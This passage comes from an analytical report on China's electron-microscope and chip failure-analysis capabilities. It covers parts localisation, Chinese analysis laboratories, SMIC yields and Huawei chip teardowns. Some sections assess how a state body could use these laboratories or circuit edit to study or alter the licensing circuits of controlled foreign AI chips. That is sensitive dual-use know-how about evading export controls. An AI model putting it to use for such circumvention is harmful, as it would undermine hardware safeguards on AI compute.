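| Guangdong | 200-kilovolt supply and magnetic lens |
| Shaanxi | 200-kilovolt supply and magnetic lens |
| Guangdong | 120-kilovolt gun and supply |
| Gansu | 100-kilovolt supply |
| Guangdong | 10-kilovolt supply |

The average order was worth about 330,000 yuan. Some of the institutes may not have been building microscopes, since Bozhong also markets these parts for particle accelerators and electron-beam lithography machines. None of the orders came from another microscope manufacturer, and none was for an electron source alone.

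None was for an ion source either. In a gallium FIB, the source is a fine needle wetted with liquid gallium. China produces nearly all the world's raw gallium, so it would not run short of the metal, but a steady beam depends on the needle and the small reservoir that feeds it. It is unclear who makes the sources in CIQTEK's FIB-SEMs.

### Stages, pumps, detectors and electronics

Bozhong and Bioland both claim to have developed their own precise stages. A Henan tender from April 2025 gives some independent evidence about the parts that hold a sample. The buyer accepted only Chinese products for a TEM holder that could heat a sample to 1,200°C, or to 800°C while measuring it electrically, but allowed imports for a system that corrects drift and helps with focusing. The buyer evidently expected to find a good enough Chinese holder but was less sure about the drift correction, though the tender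 could reflect one laboratory's preferences.

Vacuum pumps are probably among the easier parts to replace. An electron microscope usually needs a mechanical pump to remove most of the air and a turbomolecular pump, which has fast-spinning blades. A microscope with a field-emission gun usually also needs an ion pump, which has no moving parts. KYKY, the Beijing SEM maker, sells turbomolecular pumps as a separate business. Any substitute still has to run without shaking the microscope.

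Ordinary SEM detectors are old and well understood. A TEM's direct electron camera is much harder to make, because its sensor chip has to detect single electrons and survive the beam. Bioland's developers say they made their own, but they don't say who manufactured the chip. Bozhong lists no camera among its products.

The X-ray analyser is the large part most likely to be foreign, because microscope makers everywhere often buy it from specialists. Bozhong describes the analyser as an attachment to its TEM. In 2019 Guangzhou University judged Chinese analysers inadequate, but they may have improved since. Xi'an Jiaotong University wanted to buy an X-ray analyser and a detector that maps crystal orientations together with its SEM. A Chinese maker competing for such an order may have to include foreign equipment or offer weaker Chinese versions.

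The electronics that steer the beam use programmable chips and precise signal converters, and American companies lead in both. Distributors sell these general-purpose chips in large numbers. A company building a hundred or so microscopes a year needs few of them, and export officials would find it hard to block every shipment.

Software seems to be the least dependent on foreign suppliers. Huiran and CIQTEK write their own, and Bioland's runs on Huawei's HarmonyOS.

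### How a localisation rate is computed

A localisation rate by value is the cost of the parts made in China divided by the cost of all the parts. A rate by part count uses the number of parts instead of their cost. The two can differ widely, and either can be high for a machine that its maker couldn't build without imported parts.

A hypothetical field-emission SEM has 400 parts that together cost 1 million yuan. This total is realistic, since CIQTEK's gross margin implies direct costs, including labour, of 1.1 million to 1.6 million yuan per SEM.

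| Parts | Number | Cost (yuan) | Made in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chamber, lenses and stage | 210 | 420,000 | China |
| Power supplies and circuit boards, without control chips | 130 | 250,000 | China |
| Pumps and valves | 25 | 160,000 | China |
| Detectors | 10 | 80,000 | China |
| Gun, without the emitter | 5 | 40,000 | China |
| Control chips | 19 | 30,000 | Abroad |
| Emitter | 1 | 20,000 | Abroad |
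| Total | 400 | 1,000,000 | |

Chinese parts make up 380 of the 400 parts and 950,000 yuan of the 1 million yuan total, or 95% by either measure. The 20 foreign parts are 19 chips and the emitter, which produces the electron beam. Replacing all 19 chips with Chinese ones would raise the Chinese share by value to 98%, but the maker still couldn't ship a working microscope without the foreign emitter.

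The rate also depends on what counts as a part. If the maker counts the gun and the circuit boards as single Chinese parts because its own workers assembled them, the same machine becomes 100% domestic. If it includes an imported X-ray analyser costing 400,000 yuan, the rate by value drops to 68%, while the rate by part count stays at about 95%.

China's procurement rules use the value method. The State Council General Office's notice also allows the finance ministry to require that, for certain products, named key components be made and key production steps be carried out in China. Such a rule could catch the missing emitter, which a percentage never will, but only if it named the emitter and not just the gun.

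Under the same rules, a maker could also lose its price advantage by using an imported analyser. If a supplier offers the SEM from the example and lists the imported analyser as a separate product in the bid, domestic products make up 71% of the bid's cost, ignoring labour costs. This is below the 80% that Shanghai's finance bureau requires. Chinese SEM makers therefore have a commercial reason to want a good domestic analyser, even if nobody restricts the foreign ones.

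### Makers' claims and what they leave open

In a promotional article, Huiran puts the localisation rate of the complete F6000 at more than 95%, but doesn't say whether this is by value or part count, or what makes up the rest. Huiran also says it developed the field-emission gun and the magnetic lenses, which it calls "stranglehold" parts. This is more informative than the percentage, but it doesn't show where the emitter comes from. The localisation claim is believable, but it is almost no help in judging whether Huiran could keep building the F6000 after a ban.

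Bioland's claim about the TH-F120C is more specific. Ma reports that the developers made all the core parts themselves, and Global Times lists the gun, the high-voltage supply, the lens supply, the camera, the cooling system for frozen samples and the control software. The list doesn't include vacuum pumps or the chips inside the camera and power supplies. The developers also say that foreign technology restrictions and limited access to key imported components forced them to rebuild their development work. This is the most direct evidence that a parts shortage has already affected a Chinese maker, though they don't identify the parts.

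Bioland may not have done all of this work in-house. A research institute in Guangdong ordered a 120-kilovolt gun and power supply from Bozhong, and Bioland is a research institute in Guangdong that makes 120-kilovolt TEMs. The buyer could easily have been someone else, or Bioland could have wanted the parts for comparison while it developed its own. If Bioland did use them, "in-house" would be an exaggeration, but the parts would still be Chinese.

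CIQTEK's claims are the vaguest of the three. 吴 reports that the company developed the TEM-F200's core modules itself but doesn't list them. Wuxi Daily's *国仪量子登陆科创板，锡企助力“为国造仪”再启新程* (2026) describes a CIQTEK subsidiary in Wuxi, founded in 2018, that machines core components and assembles electron microscopes in volume. CIQTEK therefore probably makes many of its own mechanical parts, but a machining plant wouldn't normally make emitters or chips.

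Customs data can't settle any of these claims, because the figures for microscope parts include spares for foreign machines and leave out pumps and chips. Suppliers' declarations under the new procurement rules may not be reliable either. In a declaration for a Shanghai teaching laboratory, a supplier put the domestic share of component costs at 80% or more for 19 products from a single manufacturer, including vacuum pumps, simple probe stations, pipettes and dehumidifiers. The factory's address is a unit on the 26th floor. The supplier probably didn't work out the share separately for such different products, so the figure looks like standard wording.

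An auditor could learn much more by listing every part of one F6000, down to the emitter and the chips, and asking Huiran how long it could keep building the machine without each imported part.

### If foreign parts stopped arriving

After a ban, a maker could keep building microscopes until it ran out of any imported part it needed. If it had enough pumps for 100 machines, chips for 80 and emitters for 12, it could build 12. An American ban would affect chips and some cameras and X-ray analysers, but a maker could still buy emitters from Japan unless Japan joined the ban.

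The cheapest SEMs would be least affected, because they use a simple tungsten filament that Chinese firms can make. Production of field-emission SEMs and TEMs would depend on how good Chinese emitters are and how many Bozhong or other firms could supply. Makers would also need time to adapt, because a different emitter can change how the gun has to be set up and a different pump can add vibration. They would have to retest the whole machine before selling it with the same specifications.

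Owners of existing machines would compete for the same parts. Suppose China has 4,000 field-emission instruments, most of them imported, and each needs a new emitter every two years. They would use 2,000 emitters a year, many times what CIQTEK needs for its new machines. At a guessed price of 50,000 yuan each, that is 100 million yuan a year. Bozhong calls its electron-beam parts consumables and expects to supply other makers' microscopes, but it forecasts only 15 million yuan of revenue from all such parts in 2026 and 50 million in 2030. Its emitters would also have to fit the mounts and operating settings of Japanese and American guns.

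Makers would have to decide whether to put their remaining parts into new machines or keep them for repairs. CIQTEK offers a three-year warranty on the DB500, so if it used all its stock in new machines, it might be unable to honour the warranties on those already sold. Engineers from a Chinese maker could at least keep visiting customers after a foreign ban, whereas those from a Japanese or American supplier might have to stop.

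A ban would disrupt FIB-SEMs sooner than other microscopes if their ion sources are imported. CIQTEK promises at least 1,000 hours from each source. A factory running the beam day and night could use one up in six weeks. A state laboratory running it eight hours a day would get 125 working days from each source and need about two a year. Twenty would cover a decade if they kept well in storage. A laboratory that expected a ban could buy that many in advance, but a manufacturer would need new sources for every machine it sold.

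## Laboratory disclosures: state reliability institutes and commercial failure-analysis firms

Some of the heaviest users of FIB-SEMs in China are laboratories that analyse chips for other companies. Their disclosures fill two gaps in the trade records and tenders by showing that nanoprobers are used in China's chip-analysis business, although no Chinese microscope maker lists one for sale, and that at least one Chinese firm sells circuit edit as a service. Wintech Nano (胜科纳米), in Suzhou, offers both nanoprobing and circuit edit.

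In *胜科纳米（688757.SH）*, a broker's study of Wintech, 周 and 赵 (2025) explain that chip companies pay outside laboratories for failure analysis because the instruments are expensive and would often stand idle between projects. An outside laboratory also has no stake in whether the designer, the factory or the packaging firm is blamed for a fault. The study cites estimates that Chinese customers spent 2.74 billion yuan on outside failure analysis in 2023, and another 1.41 billion on materials analysis, which identifies what a sample contains and how it is built. Wintech earned 326 million yuan, or 7.86% of the combined total. It is one of the leading firms, so many other laboratories must own similar tools. These figures also exclude the laboratories inside chip factories.

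### Wintech Nano's tools and services

Wintech's founder opened a laboratory in Singapore in 2004 and another in Suzhou in 2012. The company listed in Shanghai on March 25, 2025, according to its 2025 accounts, and it now also has laboratories in Nanjing, Fujian, Shenzhen, Qingdao and Beijing. In an April 2026 statement on its fundraising plans, Wintech sorts its services into five generations: circuit edit, SEM cross-sections, TEM work, nanoprobing, and a fifth that is still in development.

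The nanoprobers are almost certainly imported, and most of the other tools probably are too. 周 and 赵 name Thermo Fisher, Hitachi, Zeiss and Oxford Instruments as long-standing suppliers, but no Chinese microscope maker. They also warn investors that Chinese chip-analysis laboratories generally depend on imported instruments.

Wintech says it can analyse chips made with 3-nanometre processes, a generation beyond the process used for Nvidia's Blackwell. It also reports preparing TEM slices as thin as 10 nanometres, the thin end of the range Thermo Fisher gives for such work. Its customers include Qualcomm and Broadcom, American chip designers that use the most advanced foreign factories, so it plausibly has access to samples. But the 3-nanometre claim covers the whole company, and Wintech may do some of the work in Singapore.

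The claim also applies to failure and materials analysis. Wintech gives no smallest node for circuit edit, which is harder. The company has sold the service for longer than any other, so its engineers should be experienced, though perhaps mostly with older chips.

In the first half of 2024, 77% of Wintech's revenue came from what it calls advanced processes. That category starts just below 28 nanometres, so a 14-nanometre chip counts. The percentage shows that the company does little work on very old chips, but gives little indication of how often it works on chips like Blackwell.

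Neither document gives a count of Wintech's tools, but the company's spending plans give some idea of the scale. When it listed, it planned to spend up to 297 million yuan in Suzhou, mainly on nanoprobers, FIB-SEMs and TEMs, because customers were already keeping those machines busy. It expected to finish that project by the end of 2025. In April 2026 it proposed a much larger expansion:

| Planned project | Equipment and installation (million yuan) | Purpose |
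|---|---|---|
| Suzhou headquarters | 412 | Mainly nanoprobing and the next generation of services |
| Qingdao | 288 | A new laboratory for northern China |
| Singapore | 120 | Analysis and research for customers abroad |
| AI system for chip analysis, Suzhou | 39 | Computing and software |

The Suzhou headquarters and Qingdao projects total 700 million yuan. If Wintech spent all of it on equal numbers of TEMs at 10 million yuan each and FIB-SEMs at 7 million, it could buy about 80 machines. The real number would be lower because the money also has to pay for nanoprobers, smaller equipment and installation. The plan was still a proposal that needed approval from Wintech's shareholders, the stock exchange and the securities regulator, according to 胜科纳米's *2026 年度向特定对象发行 A 股股票预案* (2026).

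The 700 million yuan is nearly twice what CIQTEK earned from all its microscopes in 2025. If Wintech placed even a fifth of those orders with Chinese makers, that would be good evidence of the quality of Chinese machines, because Wintech would lose customers if a machine were unreliable.

### Giga Force, GRG Metrology and the Taiwanese laboratories

Giga Force (季丰电子), in Shanghai, is about the same size as Wintech in this business. It earned 424 million yuan from laboratory analysis in 2025, according to a report on CIQTEK's strategic investors (2026) by Huatai United, the investment bank that sponsored CIQTEK's share sale. Giga Force also makes circuit boards for testing chips and tests finished chips in volume, which brought its total revenue to 669 million yuan. Across these businesses, it has more than 1,200 employees and about 3,000 customers, including Qualcomm, Huawei and SMIC, China's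 largest contract chipmaker.

Most of this information comes from Giga Force. Guangdong Huashang, a law firm that checked the same investors, says that where it had no independent evidence, it relied on public records and on documents or oral statements from the parties. Giga Force has also applied to list its own shares, which gives it a reason to present itself favorably, though false figures could cause the application to fail.

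GRG Metrology (广电计量), in Guangzhou, is much larger, with revenue of 3.2 billion yuan in 2024. Most of its business is other kinds of testing and calibration. It reports analysing the materials in chips down to 4 nanometres. 周 and 赵 class it as a state institution even though it is a listed company, so the line between state and commercial laboratories in China is not very clear.

Several of the other large laboratories have Taiwanese roots. MA-tek (闳康) runs laboratories in mainland China, Taiwan, Japan and the United States, and advertises nanoprobing at 3 nanometres. Sushi iST (苏试宜特) reports a limit of 5 nanometres. It grew out of the mainland business of another Taiwanese firm, iST, and now belongs to the mainland company Sushi Testing. 华测蔚思博, owned by the Chinese testing company CTI, has laboratories on both sides of the Taiwan Strait.

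A table in the broker's study lists MA-tek's 2024 revenue as 5.13 billion yuan, twelve times Wintech's, but the figure is almost certainly in New Taiwan dollars. Converted, it is about 1.1 billion yuan, nearly three times Wintech's, and it includes MA-tek's laboratories outside mainland China. If tool sales to China stopped, those laboratories could still buy new tools, and MA-tek's mainland engineers could presumably learn from colleagues who use them.

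### CEPREI and the institutes of the state groups

The best-known state laboratory in this field is the industry ministry's Fifth Electronics Research Institute in Guangzhou, usually called CEPREI (赛宝实验室). It tests whether electronic products will keep working in heat, cold, damp and vibration, and investigates why they fail. It also sells these services to companies.

周 and 赵 write that CEPREI is strongest in military products and reliability testing, where customers trust its long experience, but that it is less commercial than the private laboratories and slower to adopt new technology. Their judgement probably relies heavily on Wintech, a competitor of CEPREI whose listing documents supply most of the study's comparisons.

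Those documents contain no public statement from CEPREI about the smallest node it can analyse. A private laboratory advertises a 3-nanometre capability to win customers such as Qualcomm. CEPREI doesn't depend on such customers and may have military reasons to stay quiet, so the lack of a figure is very weak evidence that it can't analyse recent chips.

China's state electronics and space groups also run laboratories that test components for their own radars, satellites and missiles. The main electronics group is CETC, which has several institutes on the US Entity List. The two large space groups are China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation and China Aerospace Science and Industry Corporation. These laboratories mostly serve their own groups, which is probably why the broker's market survey lists none of them.

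Destructive physical analysis, a routine task in such laboratories, is closer to tampering than ordinary failure analysis is. Engineers open a working chip and look for hidden weaknesses, with no fault report to guide them and, if the chip is foreign, usually no design drawings. Makers of satellites and weapons often do this to a few chips from each batch before using the rest. An institute that does this regularly would have some useful practice for studying a controlled AI chip. It would have less for altering one, since the opened chip doesn't have to work afterwards, and components for satellites and weapons are usually much simpler than a Blackwell.

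### What accreditation proves

CEPREI publishes its accredited tests. CNAS, China's national accreditation service, sends assessors to check that a laboratory has suitable equipment, trained staff and written procedures for each accredited test. The table shows how many accredited chip-analysis items each laboratory had in September 2024 and the smallest node it had claimed by then. The figures come from Wintech's prospectus, as 周 and 赵 reproduce them.

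| Laboratory | Smallest node claimed | Failure analysis | Materials analysis | Reliability | Total items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRG Metrology | 4 nm, materials analysis | 45 | 3 | 93 | 141 |
| CEPREI | None published | 31 | 2 | 68 | 101 |
| Wintech Nano | 3 nm | 31 | 10 | 33 | 74 |
| Giga Force | 7 nm or smaller | 0 | 0 | 57 | 57 |
| Sushi iST | 5 nm | 13 | 2 | 33 | 48 |
| MA-tek | 3 nm, nanoprobing | 1 | 0 | 29 | 30 |
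| 华测蔚思博 | 5 nm or smaller, cross-sections | 0 | 0 | 26 | 26 |

The number of accredited items does not reflect a firm's skill with advanced chips. MA-tek had one accredited item in failure analysis and claimed capability at 3 nanometres, while GRG had 45 and claimed 4 nanometres. Giga Force had none, although failure analysis is an important part of its business. Wintech leads only in materials analysis, although the broker's study describes it as a leader in accreditation.

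The mismatch makes sense because accreditation suits standard tests that a laboratory repeats the same way each time, such as heating a chip for a thousand hours. Finding one bad transistor in a new design is a different job every time, and customers like Qualcomm can judge the results themselves. About two-thirds of the items at both CEPREI and GRG are in reliability, and much of that work needs ovens and test chambers more than electron microscopes.

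CEPREI also had 98 items under CMA, a separate Chinese qualification for laboratories whose results serve as official evidence. That was the most of any laboratory compared, which fits CEPREI's role as a public institute.

CEPREI's 31 failure-analysis items are good evidence of a working laboratory with standard procedures, but they don't show whether its engineers could cut a slice through a chosen transistor in a 5-nanometre chip. A research paper that named the microscope, the chip and the node would be much better evidence.

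The totals can also change quickly. Huatai United puts Giga Force at 145 CNAS items in July 2026, up from 57 less than two years earlier. Part of the rise may come from a change in counting, since the newer figure seems to cover every kind of test the company offers.

### Equipment and skill

Equipment lists are also weak evidence of skill, because a good operator may get far more out of a FIB-SEM than a beginner. Repeat business is better evidence. Wintech's revenue rose from 168 million yuan in 2021 to 415 million in 2024, and its customers would presumably have gone elsewhere if it kept misdiagnosing their chips. However, this is only evidence of skill at diagnosing chips, which doesn't establish that the firm could tamper with them.

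Wintech says that chip analysis relies heavily on experts' experience and that people still identify and measure defects largely by hand. This makes jobs slow and expensive, and laboratories struggle to pass on what their best people know. Wintech proposes to spend 82 million yuan on an AI system that would learn from the company's past cases, suggest how to approach new ones and help write the reports.

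Wintech's admission that it depends on a few experts is believable, because a company that sells expertise has a strong reason to hide such a dependence. It had a weaker reason to exaggerate the problem, since it was asking investors for money to fix it. If the admission is accurate, a state institute that bought the same machines would still be well behind Wintech until it had trained or hired people to use them.

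### Giga Force's stake in CIQTEK

Giga Force was one of four outside strategic investors in CIQTEK's share sale. According to Huatai United, CIQTEK gave preference to customers and business partners that could help it test its products, qualify as a supplier and sell equipment. Giga Force promised up to 5 million yuan, the least of the four, and ended up investing less than that. An energy company owned by Anhui province promised up to 50 million yuan.

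The agreement between the two companies has two main parts. In the first, they plan to discuss jointly developing laboratory instruments and key components, and to take part in each other's research. Giga Force describes high-precision SEMs and FIB-SEMs as essential equipment for a laboratory like its own, so its engineers could tell CIQTEK what a chip laboratory needs and test new models on real jobs.

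The second part concerns supply. The companies intend to "strengthen and consolidate" a good supply relationship, which suggests that CIQTEK has already sold Giga Force something, but the agreement mentions no specific purchase, price or delivery date. It says that Giga Force relies on imports for most of its chip-testing instruments, and it presents CIQTEK's high-speed SEMs and FIB-SEMs as a way to reduce that dependence.

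Giga Force also offers CIQTEK access to its spare-parts channels. A laboratory that runs many imported microscopes knows which parts wear out and who sells them, and that knowledge could help CIQTEK improve its own machines or find suppliers. The wording is too vague to show whether the parts would be Chinese or foreign.

Huatai United found no related-party ties between the companies, meaning that neither controlled the other and they had no common owner that the rules would count. They could still trade with each other. Giga Force is a likely test site and probable customer for CIQTEK, but the evidence doesn't show that it trusts a CIQTEK FIB-SEM with a paying customer's only sample.

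Another investor is a subsidiary of GigaDevice (兆易创新), a Beijing company that designs memory chips and microcontrollers. GigaDevice uses FIB machines for circuit edit when checking new designs. It agreed to consider CIQTEK's products among the first when it or its packaging and testing partners choose equipment, and to supply CIQTEK with chips that store the instruments' settings and calibration data. The agreement lists circuit edit among the tasks that CIQTEK's products could handle. No test result supports this, and GigaDevice's chips generally have much larger features than an AI accelerator's, so success on them would be little evidence that CIQTEK's products could edit a Blackwell chip.

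### How far a state body could use commercial laboratories

State bodies already use commercial laboratories to some extent. Wintech lists research institutes and universities among its customers. Giga Force has served Huawei and SMIC, both on the US Entity List, so restricted companies may be able to benefit from imported tools by paying an outside laboratory. But Giga Force doesn't say when it served them or what it provided, and either company may have bought only test boards. There is no published case of a commercial laboratory helping a state body to defeat the controls on a foreign chip.

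The rest is inference, but some of it is fairly safe. A state institute could probably buy ordinary images and TEM slices of an AI chip without explaining why it wanted them, since chip companies often study competitors' products and expect their laboratories to keep the work confidential. A backlog wouldn't be much of an obstacle either, since the institute could wait several weeks.

Circuit edit would be harder to buy discreetly. A normal customer supplies the design drawings and says which wire to cut. A customer who brought a foreign AI chip without drawings and asked for a change to its licensing circuit would make the purpose fairly obvious. If the United States put Wintech on the Entity List for such work, it could lose Qualcomm and Broadcom as customers and Thermo Fisher as a supplier.

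The government could overcome some of this reluctance. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support state intelligence work, and a state-controlled company like GRG would find it especially hard to refuse. But officials who wanted secrecy would have good reason to avoid a company with thousands of clients, some of them foreign. They could instead use CEPREI or a military institute and hire a few experienced engineers from the commercial laboratories.

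Wintech's Singapore laboratory might still be able to buy new tools under a ban on sales to China, and a Chinese chip designer could send samples there and get the results by email. 周 and 赵 regard the Singapore business as partial protection against trade disputes. It would be a poor choice for a state laboratory with a secret project, because the chip would have to cross two borders and the work would take place under Singapore's laws.

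## Finished chips as evidence: what production at SMIC and Huawei shows

SMIC and Huawei publish almost nothing about their failure-analysis laboratories, but their chips are much easier to study because anyone can buy a Huawei phone and cut open its processor. A working chip is indirect evidence that the laboratory behind it is effective, since a factory has to find out why its early chips fail before it can make good ones in volume.

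### Why volume production implies failure analysis

If fatal defects fall at random across a wafer, the share of chips that escape them is roughly:

yield ≈ e^(−D × A)

Here D is the number of fatal defects per square centimetre and A is the area of the die, the piece of silicon that carries the circuit. Yield therefore falls very quickly as dies get larger, as the research group Epoch AI explains in a report on Huawei's AI chips.

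Suppose a new process starts with two fatal defects per square centimetre. A phone processor of 140 square millimetres, the size of Huawei's Kirin 9030, would have a yield of 6%. Huawei's main AI chip of 2026, the Ascend 950, has two dies of about 400 square millimetres each, and only one die in 3,000 would work. A wafer has room for about 140 of these dies, so the factory would get about one good die from every 20 wafers.

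Epoch AI's estimates for 2026 include about 1.07 million Ascend 950s. At that yield, making them would take about 45 million wafers. 3DTested, a technology site, gives a projection that SMIC's capacity for advanced chips will reach 60,000 wafers a month in 2026, or 720,000 a year. If Epoch AI is even roughly right, SMIC must have far fewer defects than in this example.

Inspection machines can catch some defects, such as particles and scratches on the wafer, during production without anyone opening a chip. But they can miss a gap inside a wire or a residue in a gate, which may then appear only in an electrical test. Unless engineers can locate and identify such a defect, they have to guess which of hundreds of production steps caused it. Volume production at an advanced node is therefore good evidence that somebody is locating faults inside transistors and wiring, but it doesn't show who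 is doing it or whose instruments they use.

### The yield-learning cycle

The wiring in N+3, SMIC's newest process in production, is one example of what its engineers have to control. In *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, a teardown for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) found that the narrowest wires repeat every 32.5 nanometres. Export controls keep SMIC from buying extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns. SMIC instead prints coarser lines with older machines and uses the edges of those lines as guides for finer ones, apparently twice in a row for this layer.

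The factory then etches trenches and fills them with copper. In Ahmad and Wagner's images, the trenches are visibly narrower at the bottom. A slight taper helps copper fill a trench without gaps, but Ahmad and Wagner attribute the size of this taper to the trenches' depth and tight spacing.

Suppose the copper still leaves gaps in some wires. The factory tests every chip on the wafer and maps the failures. Memory blocks are especially useful because each failing bit has an address that matches a known place on the chip. Engineers compare the map with production records, and if the failures cluster on wafers that went through one etching machine, they suspect that machine. They take a few failed chips, narrow the fault to one wire, cut a slice and find the gap in a TEM.

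Process engineers then change the shape of the trench or the way they deposit the copper, and try the change on some of the wafers. If those wafers have a better yield than the others, the engineers adopt the change and start on the next most common defect. A wafer usually spends two or three months in an advanced factory, so factories run many of these investigations at once and also make test wafers with only the layers in question.

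Factories around the world normally buy the tools for this cycle from a few suppliers:

| Step | Tool | Usual suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Check wafers during production | CD-SEM, inspection machine | Hitachi, KLA |
| Test chips and map failures | Electrical tester | Advantest, Teradyne |
| Find the rough location | Thermal or laser microscope | Hamamatsu, Thermo Fisher |
| Measure single transistors | Nanoprober | Thermo Fisher, Hitachi |
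| Cut a slice | FIB-SEM | Thermo Fisher, Zeiss, Hitachi |
| Image the defect | TEM | Thermo Fisher, JEOL, Hitachi |

SMIC probably uses imported tools for most of these steps. According to TrendForce's *China's Chip Tool Push* (2026), Chinese suppliers have a smaller share of the Chinese market for CD-SEMs than for any other chipmaking tool except lithography machines. It describes Wellrun's CD-SEMs for volume production at 22 nanometres and for research at 14, neither of which is advanced enough for N+3. Wellrun is almost certainly the company that Jin's article calls Huiran Microelectronics.

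### Teardowns from 2023 to 2026

TechInsights did most of the published teardowns of the phone chips that SMIC made for Huawei. A news report on the industry forum SemiWiki summarises TechInsights' findings on the Mate 60 Pro and Mate 70 phones, and the technology site Wccftech covers the Pura 70 Ultra.

| Chip | Phone | SMIC process | Who examined it | Date of findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9000S | Mate 60 Pro | N+2 (7 nm) | TechInsights | 2023 |
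| Kirin 9010 | Pura 70 Ultra | N+2 | TechInsights | 2024 |
| Kirin 9020 | Mate 70 | N+2 | TechInsights | December 2024 |
| Kirin 9030 and 9030 Pro | Mate 80 series | N+3 | TechInsights; SemiAnalysis | December 2025; June 2026 |
| Kirin 9050 Pro | Mate 90 Pro Max | N+3 and N+2 dies, bonded together | A laboratory working for Geekerwan | October 2026 |

TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) concluded that N+3 is an improved 7-nanometre process and that its features are still significantly larger than those of the 5-nanometre processes at TSMC and Samsung. A week later, TechInsights' *Huawei Mate 80 Pro Max Teardown Confirms Kirin 9030 Pro* (2025) described its performance as approaching the 5-nanometre class. Ahmad and Wagner measured N+3 at 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre, about 5% denser than TSMC's 6-nanometre process and, on their figures, about 18% less dense than its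 5-nanometre one.

The features of SMIC's N+3 process are not much larger than those in Nvidia's Blackwell. Its gates repeat every 57 nanometres and its fins every 30 to 32, against about 50 and 30 for the Blackwell. A broken wire in a Kirin 9030, which is made on N+3, is therefore nearly as hard to find as one in a Blackwell. Engineers who can find one in the Kirin could probably image one in the Blackwell with the same tools.

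Huawei unveiled its newest chip, the Kirin 9050 Pro, in a folding phone on September 7, 2026. Caixin's *Huawei Unveils First Mass-Produced Logic-Folding Chip in New Tri-Fold Phone* (2026) calls it the company's first mass-produced chip with a "logic-folding" design. Geekerwan, a video channel, had the chip cut open. According to Bùi's *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design*, copper joints bond two dies together, and about 80,000 vertical connections link them to the base of the package.

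Each major block of the chip spans both dies. In the fastest processor core, most of the calculating circuits are on the upper die and the nearest memory is on the lower. A fault could be in either die or in the joints between them, and Huawei probably can't test a whole block until after bonding. If the chip is in mass production, Huawei and its suppliers must have some way to trace faults in stacked dies. But neither Huawei nor SMIC has confirmed the processes used for the two dies, and Huawei's production volume is unknown.

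### Yields of phone and AI chips

No measured yield for these Kirin chips appears to be public. TrendForce has described N+2 as the most stable and highest-yielding of China's advanced processes, but without giving a percentage. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) accepts that SMIC can make a production-quality phone chip on N+3, but predicts low yields for the much larger AI chips and concludes that the process won't be viable for them.

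The most specific yield estimate for AI chips comes from Morgan Stanley, which put the Ascend 910B's yield at 30% in 2025 and expected 70% by 2027, according to Wccftech's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC’s Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%*. Wccftech is an unreliable source for the bank's numbers, because it puts SMIC's expected 2025 revenue from Huawei's AI chips at 58.5 million yuan, which would pay for only 1,170 chips at the quoted price of 50,000 yuan per 910B. The revenue figure probably has the wrong unit, though the percentages may still be right.

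3DTested reports a SemiAnalysis estimate that Huawei could get more than 5 million 910B dies in the last quarter of 2026, even with a yield below 50%, if SMIC gave half its advanced capacity to Ascend chips. But half of SMIC's 60,000 advanced wafers a month is 90,000 wafers a quarter, and with room for about 80 dies on each, 5 million good dies would need a yield of nearly 70%. The "below 50%" figure is also an assumption about future production, not a measurement.

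The 910C combines two 910B dies, each about 665 square millimetres according to Epoch AI. At that size, Morgan Stanley's 30% yield implies 0.18 fatal defects per square centimetre, and its 70% yield implies 0.054. The table applies both defect densities to smaller dies.

| Die | Area (mm²) | Yield at 0.18 defects per cm² | Yield at 0.054 defects per cm² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9030 | 140 | 78% | 93% |
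| Ascend 950, each of two | 400 | 48% | 81% |
| Ascend 910B | 665 | 30% | 70% |

The same factory, with equally skilled engineers, could therefore get good yields on phone chips and poor yields on large AI chips. The Kirin 9030 and Ascend 950 use the newer N+3 process, which probably has more defects than N+2, so their real yields may be lower than the table shows. Epoch AI thinks Huawei made the 950's dies smaller than the 910C's to improve yield.

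Epoch AI's output estimate casts doubt on TechInsights' prediction that N+3 wouldn't be viable for AI chips, but it doesn't show that the yield is good. SMIC could make the 2.14 million dies for those Ascend 950s from about 30,000 wafers at a 50% yield. At a 10% yield it would need about 150,000 wafers, or roughly a fifth of its projected advanced capacity, which would be very wasteful but possible.

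Even a 10% yield on a die this large implies about 0.6 fatal defects per square centimetre, less than a third of the density in the earlier example. SMIC also has a strong reason to improve its yield. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes SMIC's limited manufacturing capacity as a more immediate constraint on Chinese AI chips than design skill, so every bad die means one fewer chip for customers.

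### Do low yields mean weak analysis?

A yield of 30% could mean that SMIC's engineers are slow to find defects, or that they know the cause but can't remove it. N+3's narrowest wires apparently need two rounds of edge-guided patterning, while TSMC's 6-nanometre process seems to need only one. The extra steps add chances for error and make the layers harder to align. A TEM can show that two layers are misaligned, but correcting the misalignment may take a better lithography machine.

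Changes in yield over time would be more informative than a single figure. If SMIC's yield rises from 30% to 70% in two years, as Morgan Stanley forecasts, the company will have to remove about 70% of its fatal defects, which would be hard without good failure analysis.

The progress from N+2 to N+3 is better documented. Huawei's first N+2 phone chip appeared in 2023 and its first N+3 chip about two years later. In that time SMIC cut the spacing of its narrowest wires by 19% and the height of its basic logic cells by 9.5%. Each change would have introduced new kinds of defects, and SMIC fixed enough of them to supply chips for a flagship phone.

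### Foreign dies, tools and know-how

Not every Huawei chip is evidence of what SMIC can make. Epoch AI cites a teardown that found logic dies made by TSMC in the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading AI chip of 2025. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 430,000 more 910Cs in 2026, partly from stockpiled foreign parts. Huawei's phone chips are therefore better evidence of SMIC's abilities than the total number of Ascends. The Ascend 950 should be better evidence than the 910C because Epoch AI identifies its process as SMIC's N+3, but no published teardown seems to have confirmed this yet.

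Most of the failure analysis behind SMIC's chips probably relied on imported instruments. The United States put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019 and SMIC in 2020, but microscopes the companies had already bought would still have been usable while SMIC developed N+2. SMIC's listing was also less strict than Huawei's. Its presumption of denial covered only items uniquely needed to make chips at 10 nanometres and below, which doesn't include a general-purpose TEM. SMIC could also have bought Japanese instruments.

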